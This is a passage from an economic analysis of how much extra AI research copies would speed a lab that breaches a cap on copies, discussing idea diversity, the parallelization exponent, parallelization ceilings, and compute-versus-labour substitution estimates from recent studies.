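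Many copies that pursue the same hypothesis will mostly learn the same thing, so research requires more variety. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents generate 37,802 ideas from shared sets of papers on AI and machine learning, using six language models and four ways of organising the agents' work. An expanded version covered 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields. The AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did. Only 10.5% raised a research question absent from the starting papers, though 90.4% introduced a new method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they started from five papers, while the human authors could draw on years of reading and laboratory experience.

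*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also found that AI ideas covered a narrower range than human ones and concentrated heavily on combining existing work. This held across model families and scientific fields. The usual tests of an AI's creativity can miss this problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, points out that a thousand ideas may each look new compared with the existing literature and still follow a handful of templates.

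### One researcher cloned a thousand times

The evidence bears on an older dispute about whether copying one able researcher is as good as hiring many. If a laboratory could duplicate Ava, its best researcher, without limit, those who count each copy as another researcher argue that a hundred Avas could well outperform a hundred new employees. Talented people are scarce, so each new employee is likely to be less able than the last, while every Ava is as good as the first. The Avas would begin with the same ideas and training, but they could retrain and develop new interests, as other researchers do. They would also work on many tasks in parallel, so repeated answers to a single question are a poor model of what they could do.

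Critics agree that two or three Avas would do about two or three times as much as one, but expect the returns to shrink as the number grows. If a software company replaced all its engineers with Avas, nobody there would notice the mistakes that Ava tends to overlook. They also think science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement between people who think differently, rather than through lone geniuses.

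The Avas' similarity does little harm when they port software or run experiments that someone else has designed, but it does much more when they choose research directions or review each other's work. The critics seem to be right about shared blind spots, since language models make correlated errors. A defector's position is also less favourable than the one in the thought experiment. Its rivals already have many Avas, perhaps a hundred thousand, and its gain comes from the nine hundred thousand it adds to its own first hundred thousand, which will have tried most of what comes naturally to an Ava.

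### Making copies differ on purpose

An operator can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions. In the product study, giving each session a random persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised diversity almost to the human level. Random design constraints helped nearly as much. Random Shakespeare sonnets barely helped, which suggests the differences have to be relevant to the task. More eccentric personas, including Martians, moved the ideas further from human ones, but they still clustered.

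A higher diversity score may also reflect more varied wording instead of more ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Across twelve topics, prompts asking for originality or an unusual poet's voice reliably raised the diversity scores. But the effective number of distinct ideas, which gives rare ones less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues criticize claims that models are all converging, and note that people might choose the river just as often. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that varied prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions as a whole still leaned heavily towards digital technology.

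In a small test closer to research, *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) gave a model the backgrounds of 24 researchers in three areas of AI and asked it for one project for each. The projects suited their intended researchers better than they suited the others, so the backgrounds influenced the model's ideas, but some ideas were still repeated across researchers.

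Changing how a model picks its words can also help. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this on a language model that refines a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. The method pushes simultaneous attempts to differ from each other. On 61 school mathematics problems that the ordinary method had never solved, at least one of the new attempts was right 54% of the time. The corresponding gain on harder problems was 17 percentage points. Part of these gains may be luck, since a fresh batch of ordinary attempts would also solve some problems the first batch missed. The method did not help on problems that the model already solved in more than about a third of its attempts.

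Giving the copies different tools seems to help less with their choice of topics. In the expanded study of research ideas, agents that could search the literature moved further from their starting papers than those that couldn't, but not much closer to where human research went next. In the product study, a pool of models from several companies did well. But it scored only slightly higher than its best member, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.756 alone, and rivals that comply with the cap can also mix models.

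The surest way to prevent duplication is to give each copy a different problem. This requires enough good problems, and copies may be worse at finding them than at solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of research mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. A sensible operator would also assign the most promising problems first, so a defector's additional copies would get the less promising ones. This is one reason to expect a parallelization exponent below one.

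Further training could make copies differ more deeply, as different careers do for people. None of these experiments tested copies that had each learned from months of separate work, so Ava's defenders may still be right about retraining. But retraining would make the copies more expensive to run. If it changes all of a model's weights, running a hundred specialists takes a hundred sets of weights in memory, and the chips can no longer serve them all in one batch.

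## How much faster does research go with ten times as many AI researchers?

Coordination and duplication both reduce what an additional copy contributes to research. Economists summarise such losses with one exponent in a standard law of progress, which goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δR^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, a convenient measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is research effort, the combined input of people, AI copies and experimental compute, and δ is a constant that converts effort into progress.

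The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how strongly the pace of research responds to effort. Economists call the effect of a λ below one "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing the law by A gives the growth rate, δR^λ/A^β, so if β is 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate from the same effort.

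Multiplying effort by k multiplies the pace by k^λ.

| Research effort | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 10 | 32 |

β doesn't affect these numbers because the defector and its rivals start from the same technology. If everyone's effort stays constant, β doesn't affect the time needed to reach a given level of technology either. With ten times the effort and λ = 0.5, the defector gets in one year to where its rivals arrive after three years and two months.

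However, a defector multiplies only its copies, while R also includes people and experimental compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result to estimate how much each input matters. If a firm minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input. For example, if copies made up 10% of a laboratory's research spending, 1% more copies would add 0.1% to R. If that elasticity stayed constant, ten times as many copies would raise R by about 26% and, at λ = 0.5, the pace of research by about 12%.

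Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of research spending goes to running copies, since the laboratories publish almost nothing about it. Under a cap, that share would also understate the value of an extra copy, because firms that want to run more copies than the cap allows would gain more from an extra copy than it costs.

### Weak evidence for λ

Economists can learn little about λ from the history of AI research, because effort and technology have both grown fairly steadily. When growth is steady, the law implies that β times the growth rate of technology equals λ times the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes λ and β equal, but both could be 0.3 or both could be 1. Either value fits the same history, but if a defector suddenly increased its research effort tenfold, its pace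 of research would double if λ is 0.3 and rise tenfold if λ is 1.

Even the ratio of λ to β is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same law and also estimates only combinations of its parameters, not λ alone.

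The values of λ in use therefore depend a lot on judgement. In debates about automated AI research, 0.4 counts as a harsh penalty, and it seems to come from studies of software engineering. The choice can matter a lot. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) finds that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1, which makes the penalty harsher, adds about five years to the timeline in a model of rapid AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson.

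Values of λ measured for people may not apply to AI. Each added human researcher contributes less partly because a growing field hires less able people. AI copies avoid that problem, which suggests a higher λ, but they tend to duplicate each other's ideas, which suggests a lower one.

Laboratories could measure λ more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving some teams more labour and others more experimental compute, perhaps using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

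The law itself might also be wrong. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists many studies of AI and growth that rely on it, but also describes a rival family of models in which a growing research workforce spreads out over more kinds of products, so progress on each product is no faster than before. If those models are right, a defector's extra copies would let it work on more technologies at once, but it wouldn't pull ahead in any field where its rivals were already working.

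### A ceiling on useful effort

If λ is constant, adding enough researchers can make research go arbitrarily fast. Suppose a robot factory's engineers need a year to double its productivity. At λ = 0.5, about 2.8 billion times the effort would double it in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) uses a similar factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* to argue that this is absurd. Engineers have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, usually over several rounds, and no number of today's engineers with today's tools could do all that in ten minutes.

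Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore proposes that effective research effort equals either the raw effort or the amount that "parallelization technology" can support, whichever is smaller. Parallelization technology is his term for whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

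Suppose the technology can support at most five times the effort of the compliant rivals. A defector with ten times their effort could then use only half of it. At λ = 0.5, its research would go 2.2 times as fast as theirs instead of 3.2 times, and even a hundred times their effort would not make it faster. If the rivals were already using all the effort the technology can support, extra effort would gain the defector nothing.

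One reason for a ceiling is what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. Some computations can't begin until others have finished, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each sequence shorter. Training runs can take three months or longer, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

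If a project needs six rounds of experiments, and each round takes a month and builds on the last, it will take six months however many copies work on it. With enough chips, the defector can test 1,000 variants in each round while its rivals test 100. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. Running ten times as many experiments therefore increases the gain from each round by about 30%.

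Researchers also can't try everything at once. A model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each weight could take only two values. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

The other reason is that researchers must coordinate. Trammell expects AI teams to do this much better than human ones, since copies need no onboarding, can share code and experimental records, and presumably won't leave to found competing companies. He considers the copies' similarity a severe limitation for now, because a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers may eventually be able to make copies more varied than any human team.

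He concludes that replacing people with AI could raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump, but it would remain finite. What happens later depends on how fast the ceiling keeps rising once AI does all the research and better algorithms keep adding to the number of AI researchers:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard law still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates explosively, only more slowly.
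- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

In the last case, a defector would eventually have so many copies that adding more would not speed up its research.

One objection is that this argument applies to technological progress but not to production, so an economy could still grow explosively by having robots build more robots. Another is that it applies to how many researchers can usefully work at once, not to how fast or how well each one works. A harsh limit on parallel work makes speed more valuable, which favours compliant rivals that run their permitted copies faster.

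Coordination problems may also be temporary. If copies gain lasting memories, or can exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages, they might work together almost as a single mind. Research steps that must be done one after another would still slow them down.

The biggest gap in Trammell's argument is that nobody knows where the ceiling is. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to use them. If today's ceiling is a thousand times the rivals' effort, it won't slow a defector with k = 10. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The experimenters would have to distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.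 The history of such a problem might also help. If past improvements work independently of each other, researchers could have found them simultaneously, but if each one depends on the last, they probably had to find them in order.

### Why more copies can't replace better ones

The standard law combines all research effort into one number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. As Tadepalli points out, the law implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

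In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many different tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. Every task contributes to the result, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. As the number of copies grows, people can concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, but those tasks increasingly hold everything up. Even with unlimited copies, research capacity can't exceed

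(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone. If σ is zero, this is 1/(1 − α), the same limit as in Amdahl's law. A higher σ gives a higher limit because abundant work of one kind can partly replace scarce work of another.

The table applies Tadepalli's model with σ = 0.61, his central value. The first column gives the size of the AI workforce as the number of researchers who would do the same work on the tasks that AI can do. The other columns give research capacity relative to that of the human staff alone.

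| AI workforce relative to human staff | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

Suppose a defector has 1,000 AI workers for each human on its staff and its rivals have 100. If AI can do half the tasks, the defector has only 6% more research capacity than its rivals and, at λ = 0.5, progresses 3% faster. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the defector has three times its rivals' capacity and progresses 74% faster. Extra copies therefore help much more when the model is highly capable, so a cap might matter little at first but a great deal later.

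The numbers depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation, but considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is 10 if σ is 0 and about 760,000 if σ is 0.83. The model may also overstate the benefit of large numbers of copies, because it still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task.

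More capable models raise the ceiling. To estimate how fast, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At σ = 0.61, each doubling raises the ceiling about tenfold. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, though Tadepalli attributes roughly half of this growth to more computing power rather than better software. A defector whose copies can do only half the tasks would therefore gain far more from a somewhat better model than from ten times the copies, provided it had enough copies to make use of the higher ceiling.

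Cunningham and colleagues assume that more copies can substitute for better models, at a rate they estimate from older research. They estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies. Ten times as many copies would then be equivalent to a gain of 8 to 15 points. The paper's estimates for algorithms and training compute imply that the best models gain about 17 points a year, so the defector's extra copies would do as much for its AI workforce as five to eleven months of progress in the models. The rate comes from 2023 data, so it may be quite different for current models.

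### Slow corporations

A thought experiment makes a large speedup seem much more plausible. It compares two imaginary AI companies. NormalCorp has a year to do research. SlowCorp has the same total computing power, but only a week to use it, a fifth of the staff and no researchers of above-average ability. SlowCorp would surely achieve much less, perhaps a tenth as much or even less.

AutomatedCorp differs from NormalCorp in the opposite direction than SlowCorp does. It has fifty times as many researchers, all of them world-class, and they think fifty times faster. If the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes research at least ten times faster, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp seems likely to do about the same. Proponents of the argument guess that this second step would speed up research about twentyfold, because it involves a larger increase in staff. Chan and colleagues offer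 a simpler version of the argument, which is that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

The argument depends on symmetry. If dividing the workforce by ten slows research a lot, multiplying it by ten should speed it up a lot, unless today's companies happen to have just reached the size where returns run out. Researchers with brains fifty times slower than ours could make the same argument about becoming like us, and they would be right. The argument assumes that λ in the standard law stays roughly the same well above today's level of effort, and Trammell's ceiling is a reason to doubt that.

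The two steps may also differ because AI companies have adapted their methods to the mix of people and chips they have. A company that suddenly lost most of its time would therefore do terribly. A SlowCorp that had always worked under such limits would do better, perhaps by training models in a day on many more chips at once. The losses from suddenly shrinking a company therefore exaggerate the gains from enlarging one.

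Even if the twentyfold estimate is right, breaking a cap would probably speed up research much less. AutomatedCorp has faster and better researchers as well as more of them, and a defector would gain only the extra numbers. At λ = 0.4, having fifty times as many workers speeds up research about fivefold, while making every worker fifty times faster could speed it up as much as fiftyfold, if experiments kept up. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage would therefore come from having faster and better researchers, which a cap on copies doesn't prohibit.

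### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had about 30,000 AI agents running at once on one platform, but had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. According to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

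Suppose the company has 3,000 researchers and 30,000 agents, and count only labour as research effort. If each agent did as much as a researcher, total effort would be eleven times the human level, and at λ = 0.5 research would go 3.3 times as fast. For the pace to stay below double at that λ, the agents would have to do less than the work of 9,000 researchers, or under a third of a researcher's work each. If each agent did match a researcher, λ would have to be below about 0.29. The finding that the pace has not doubled doesn't show whether the agents are weak or λ is low, but it counts against any estimate that treats 30,000 agents as 30,000 researchers and also assumes a high λ.

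Tadepalli's ceiling could also explain the result. If AI could do 26% of research tasks and σ were 0.61, unlimited copies would raise research capacity at most 2.2-fold, and at λ = 0.5 the pace would rise by less than half. But the 26% isn't really a measurement of α, because it covers only work that AI does with little supervision, and AI also helps with much of the rest. Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 categories but published only overall shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use the categories in his estimates.

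Survey results are more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of roughly four times from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model. People may overestimate how much AI helps them. They may also be right about their own tasks while the company still waits for experiments and decisions, so individual productivity could rise fourfold without doubling the company's pace.

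The lack of a sustained doubling does not rule out large gains. A defector that kept up 1.9 times its rivals' pace, just short of a doubling, would gain almost eleven months on them every year. The agents may also do many jobs besides research, and their work in the summer of 2026 may not improve a finished model until months later.

A defector would care more about how much the next 270,000 agents would add to the first 30,000, which can't be worked out from a company's total gain from AI. OpenAI has come closer to testing this. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But that share probably started very small, so even OpenAI's results would be a poor guide to what more copies would add to an AI workforce already at the cap.

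## When do chips for experiments become the limit?

AI research uses chips in two ways. A copy trying to improve a training method needs chips to run on (inference compute). To find out whether its idea works, it also needs chips to train one model with the change and one without (experimental compute). Ideas that help small models can fail in large ones, so researchers repeat promising tests at larger sizes, and a test at nearly the size of a frontier model takes nearly as much compute as training one. A defector with ten times as many copies may therefore have ten times as many ideas to test on the same chips.

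### Same chips, or more of them?

Without more chips, a defector can run many more copies at full speed only by cutting back other uses of its chips, including the experiments the copies need.

A defector that gets more chips can divide them between copies and experiments. If both grow tenfold, so does research effort, though λ still limits how much research speeds up. But a cap on copies doesn't restrict experiments, so compliant rivals may also buy more chips for them. Breaking the cap therefore gains the defector only what the extra copies add.

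### How far copies can replace experiments

Economists often combine two inputs like these in a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. With equal weights on copies, N, and experimental compute, E, research effort is

R = (½N^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs start at 1, the compliant rivals' level. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. With ten times the copies and the same number of experiments, the expression in brackets is ½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1 = 0.55, so R is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Adding more copies can only lower that expression toward ½, so R can't exceed 2. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of N × E, which grows without limit as N increases.

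| σ | 10 times the copies | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

These numbers are for research effort. At λ = 0.5, the pace of research rises only with the square root of effort. So at σ = 0.7, ten times as many copies make research about 1.6 times as fast, and unlimited copies make it about 2.2 times as fast.

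Equal weights may overstate how much the copies contribute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If copies had a weight of one third, then at σ = 0.7 ten times as many copies would raise effort 1.7-fold instead of 2.4-fold, and the ceiling would fall from 5-fold to 2.6-fold.

The rivals' initial balance between copies and experiments matters even more. The first table assumes that 1% more of either would help them equally. A strict cap would upset that balance, because firms could keep buying chips for experiments but couldn't run more copies to design those experiments. The next table shows how much running ten times as many copies as the rivals, with the same experimental compute, would then add to research effort.

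| Rivals' starting point | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute at ten times the balanced level | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Copies and experiments in balance | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Copies at ten times the balanced level | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

A low σ therefore protects compliant rivals only if the cap is generous. Under a strict cap, copies are the scarce input, so a low σ makes extra copies more valuable.

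This also affects how much a firm gains by exceeding the cap without adding chips. Suppose research goes best when copies and experiments each get half of the research chips, but the cap limits the firm's copies to 5%. At σ = 0.7, moving to an even split would raise the firm's research effort to about three and a half times its capped level. If the firm then gave its copies three quarters of the chips, its research effort would fall by about a fifth from its level at the even split.

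### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. A company that minimises its costs buys more of whatever has become relatively cheap, and σ determines how much more:

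ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu found that compute had become much cheaper relative to wages and that companies had used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. In the CES formula, ten times the copies would then raise research effort 4.6-fold, and adding more copies would keep raising it without limit.

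But perhaps researchers need a certain number of experiments near the size of the best models, not just a certain amount of compute. As models grow, each such experiment takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version of their model in which the input is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if researchers and experiments are complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, ten times as many copies would add nothing without more experiments.

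They repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar throughout is fair for near-frontier experiments, but adjusting the price of compute brings the estimate of σ for raw compute below one. There is a good case for some adjustment, because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the effective price of compute has fallen faster than the price of chips. Still, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times the starting effort, and a ceiling that high would hardly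 matter to a defector.

The study's weakest data are on research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Once the calculation controls for training compute, research compute can't vary, so the estimate of σ depends only on whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute.

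The staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Companies don't always choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, either. A fast-growing company may not be able to hire and train people as quickly as it wants, and some companies get chips through investment deals with cloud providers.

Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The data for raw compute are better, but if raw compute were the right measure, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call the findings inconclusive.

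### Epoch AI and Forethought on the ceiling

One reason to think chips strictly limit progress is that machine learning is an experimental field. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model in which only thinking drives progress will overstate the chance of runaway improvement if experiments also matter and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need.

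Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) quotes a post by Epoch AI's researchers. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used the 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval (2014) found for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argued that this would stop an acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold. According to Davidson, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 100.

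Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research because abundant labour can get more out of the same chips. Researchers could test ideas in smaller models and extrapolate the results, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They could also stop hopeless runs early and speed up the code.

But small experiments may miss the most useful improvements. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, examines whether better algorithms alone could produce rapid progress. The improvements that help most at large scale, Josephson reports, take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related estimate that progress in the initial stage of training has made small models 1.5 times as efficient each year and frontier models 2.5 times. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

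capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer can afford larger training runs. A defector with many copies and few chips would soon reach that point. They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers found algorithms suited to large models because they were building ever larger models. With fixed chips, researchers might look for different improvements.

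Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. But total computing power and the number of researchers grew enormously over the same decade, so the record doesn't show that progress would have continued if the supply of chips had stayed fixed.

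Copies can also choose experiments better. They can read more of the earlier results, predict which tests will fail and analyse each run more thoroughly. But a defector's advantage here depends on how much a thousand copies working on each test would improve on a hundred, and rivals at the cap will already have found the obvious savings.

Davidson also objects to using the factory estimates because they typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automated AI research could involve changes of several orders of magnitude. Even a tenfold breach of the cap is well outside the measured range. This is a good reason to distrust the 0.7, but it doesn't show that the true value is higher, since a formula fitted to small changes may be either too optimistic or too pessimistic about large ones.

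Longer-run estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful. Factories took years to reorganise, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could do it in days or weeks. In principle, unlimited copies could replace the experiments entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic themselves, though Davidson accepts that this is impractical. A more realistic reorganisation would involve new research methods, but the copies would need some of the scarce chips to test those methods.

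He adds that factory data cover only the number of workers, while AI is also becoming smarter and faster. He cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. But a defector's extra copies are no smarter than the ones it already has.

His range for σ ultimately rests on a judgement about how fast research could go. He applies the CES formula directly to the pace of progress, without λ, and finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up today's research by less than ten times. He therefore rules out a σ below about 0.77 and thinks 0.83 to 1 most likely. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold limit on effort limits the increase in pace to about threefold, so someone who shares his intuition about pace would need a still higher σ. He bases the judgement on conversations with AI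 researchers and calls his note rough. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could increase 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

History provides another argument against a low σ, but only for raw compute. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the scarce input long ago, and AI companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, which they plainly aren't. The argument fails if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has hardly grown and companies have to keep buying chips just to maintain it.

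For a tenfold breach from a balanced start, the dispute over σ matters little. Research effort rises 2.4-fold at Epoch AI's σ of 0.7 and between 2.8-fold and 3.2-fold in Forethought's range. At λ = 0.5, the defector's research would be about 1.6 times as fast as its rivals' on Epoch AI's figure and 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast on Forethought's. The dispute matters more for a thousandfold breach (k = 1,000), where effort would rise 4.5-fold at σ = 0.7 and between 10-fold and 32-fold in Forethought's range.

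### When better software stretches the same chips

The CES formula describes research at one moment. Another model holds the number of chips constant while algorithms improve. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. N and E then both double, so R doubles too, whatever the value of σ.

If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate in the standard law of progress, δR^λ/A^β, is proportional to A^(λ−β). Whether progress becomes self-sustaining then depends on whether λ is larger than β. It doesn't depend on σ, which measures how well copies can replace experiments.

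This requires software to improve both uses of chips equally. If it reduced the compute needed to run copies but barely reduced the compute needed for experiments, experiments would again become the scarce input. The same would happen if useful experiments had to be almost as large as the newest model and the company kept using its efficiency gains to train more capable models, because each experiment would grow enough to cancel the gains. A company could avoid this for a while by keeping its models' capability constant and training them with less compute.

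Under a cap, compliant rivals can use efficiency gains to run more experiments but not more copies. Suppose copies and experiments are in balance when the cap takes effect, and software then becomes ten times as efficient. If everyone uses the gain only for experiments, the rivals will have ten times as much experimental compute as would balance their copies. At σ = 0.7, a defector that runs ten times as many copies as its rivals throughout would see its advantage in research effort rise from 2.4 times to 4.2 times theirs. Rivals could limit this increase by using some of the gains to make their permitted copies faster or more capable. Otherwise, a fixed cap becomes stricter, and violating it more valuable, as software improves.

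### How companies divide their chips

The best public figures on how companies use their chips are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and development, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Roughly 10% of the $5 billion went to the final training runs for released models, such as GPT-4.5, and the rest went to experiments and other development work.

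These numbers are rough because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI spread some of its research costs. The cost estimate for GPT-4.5 is also partly guesswork, based on a range of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. OpenAI's total has since grown, and Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for 2025.

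Two smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from the companies' stock-market filings that final training runs took 22.6% of research and development computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times as large as either company's.

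Not all of the rest went to experiments in the strict sense. Denain and Wu also count generating synthetic training data, which means running existing models, and training models that the companies never released. They note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because chips sit idle between runs or while someone finds a bug. Extra copies could reduce this idle time without extra chips by watching the runs and fixing faults as soon as they occur.

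The OpenAI figures also appear to conflict with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute was a third of training compute. If 90% of research and development computing went to something other than final training runs, that share cost about nine times as much as those runs. Their estimate of σ wouldn't be affected if the assumption was off by the same factor every year. But if that factor changed as the companies grew, the error could distort both versions, especially the one for near-frontier experiments.

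None of these figures measures how many chips ran research copies, which hardly existed in 2024. The clearest evidence that they have since become more common is in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of that model on 9 July, which reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. A rise from 0.05% to 5% would have very different effects on experiments than a rise from 0.5% to 50%.

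Token use by OpenAI's internal agents grew only about 22-fold in the same period. The gap could have several causes, such as larger models that need more chip time per token. OpenAI cautions that these numbers measure adoption but don't on their own show research progress.

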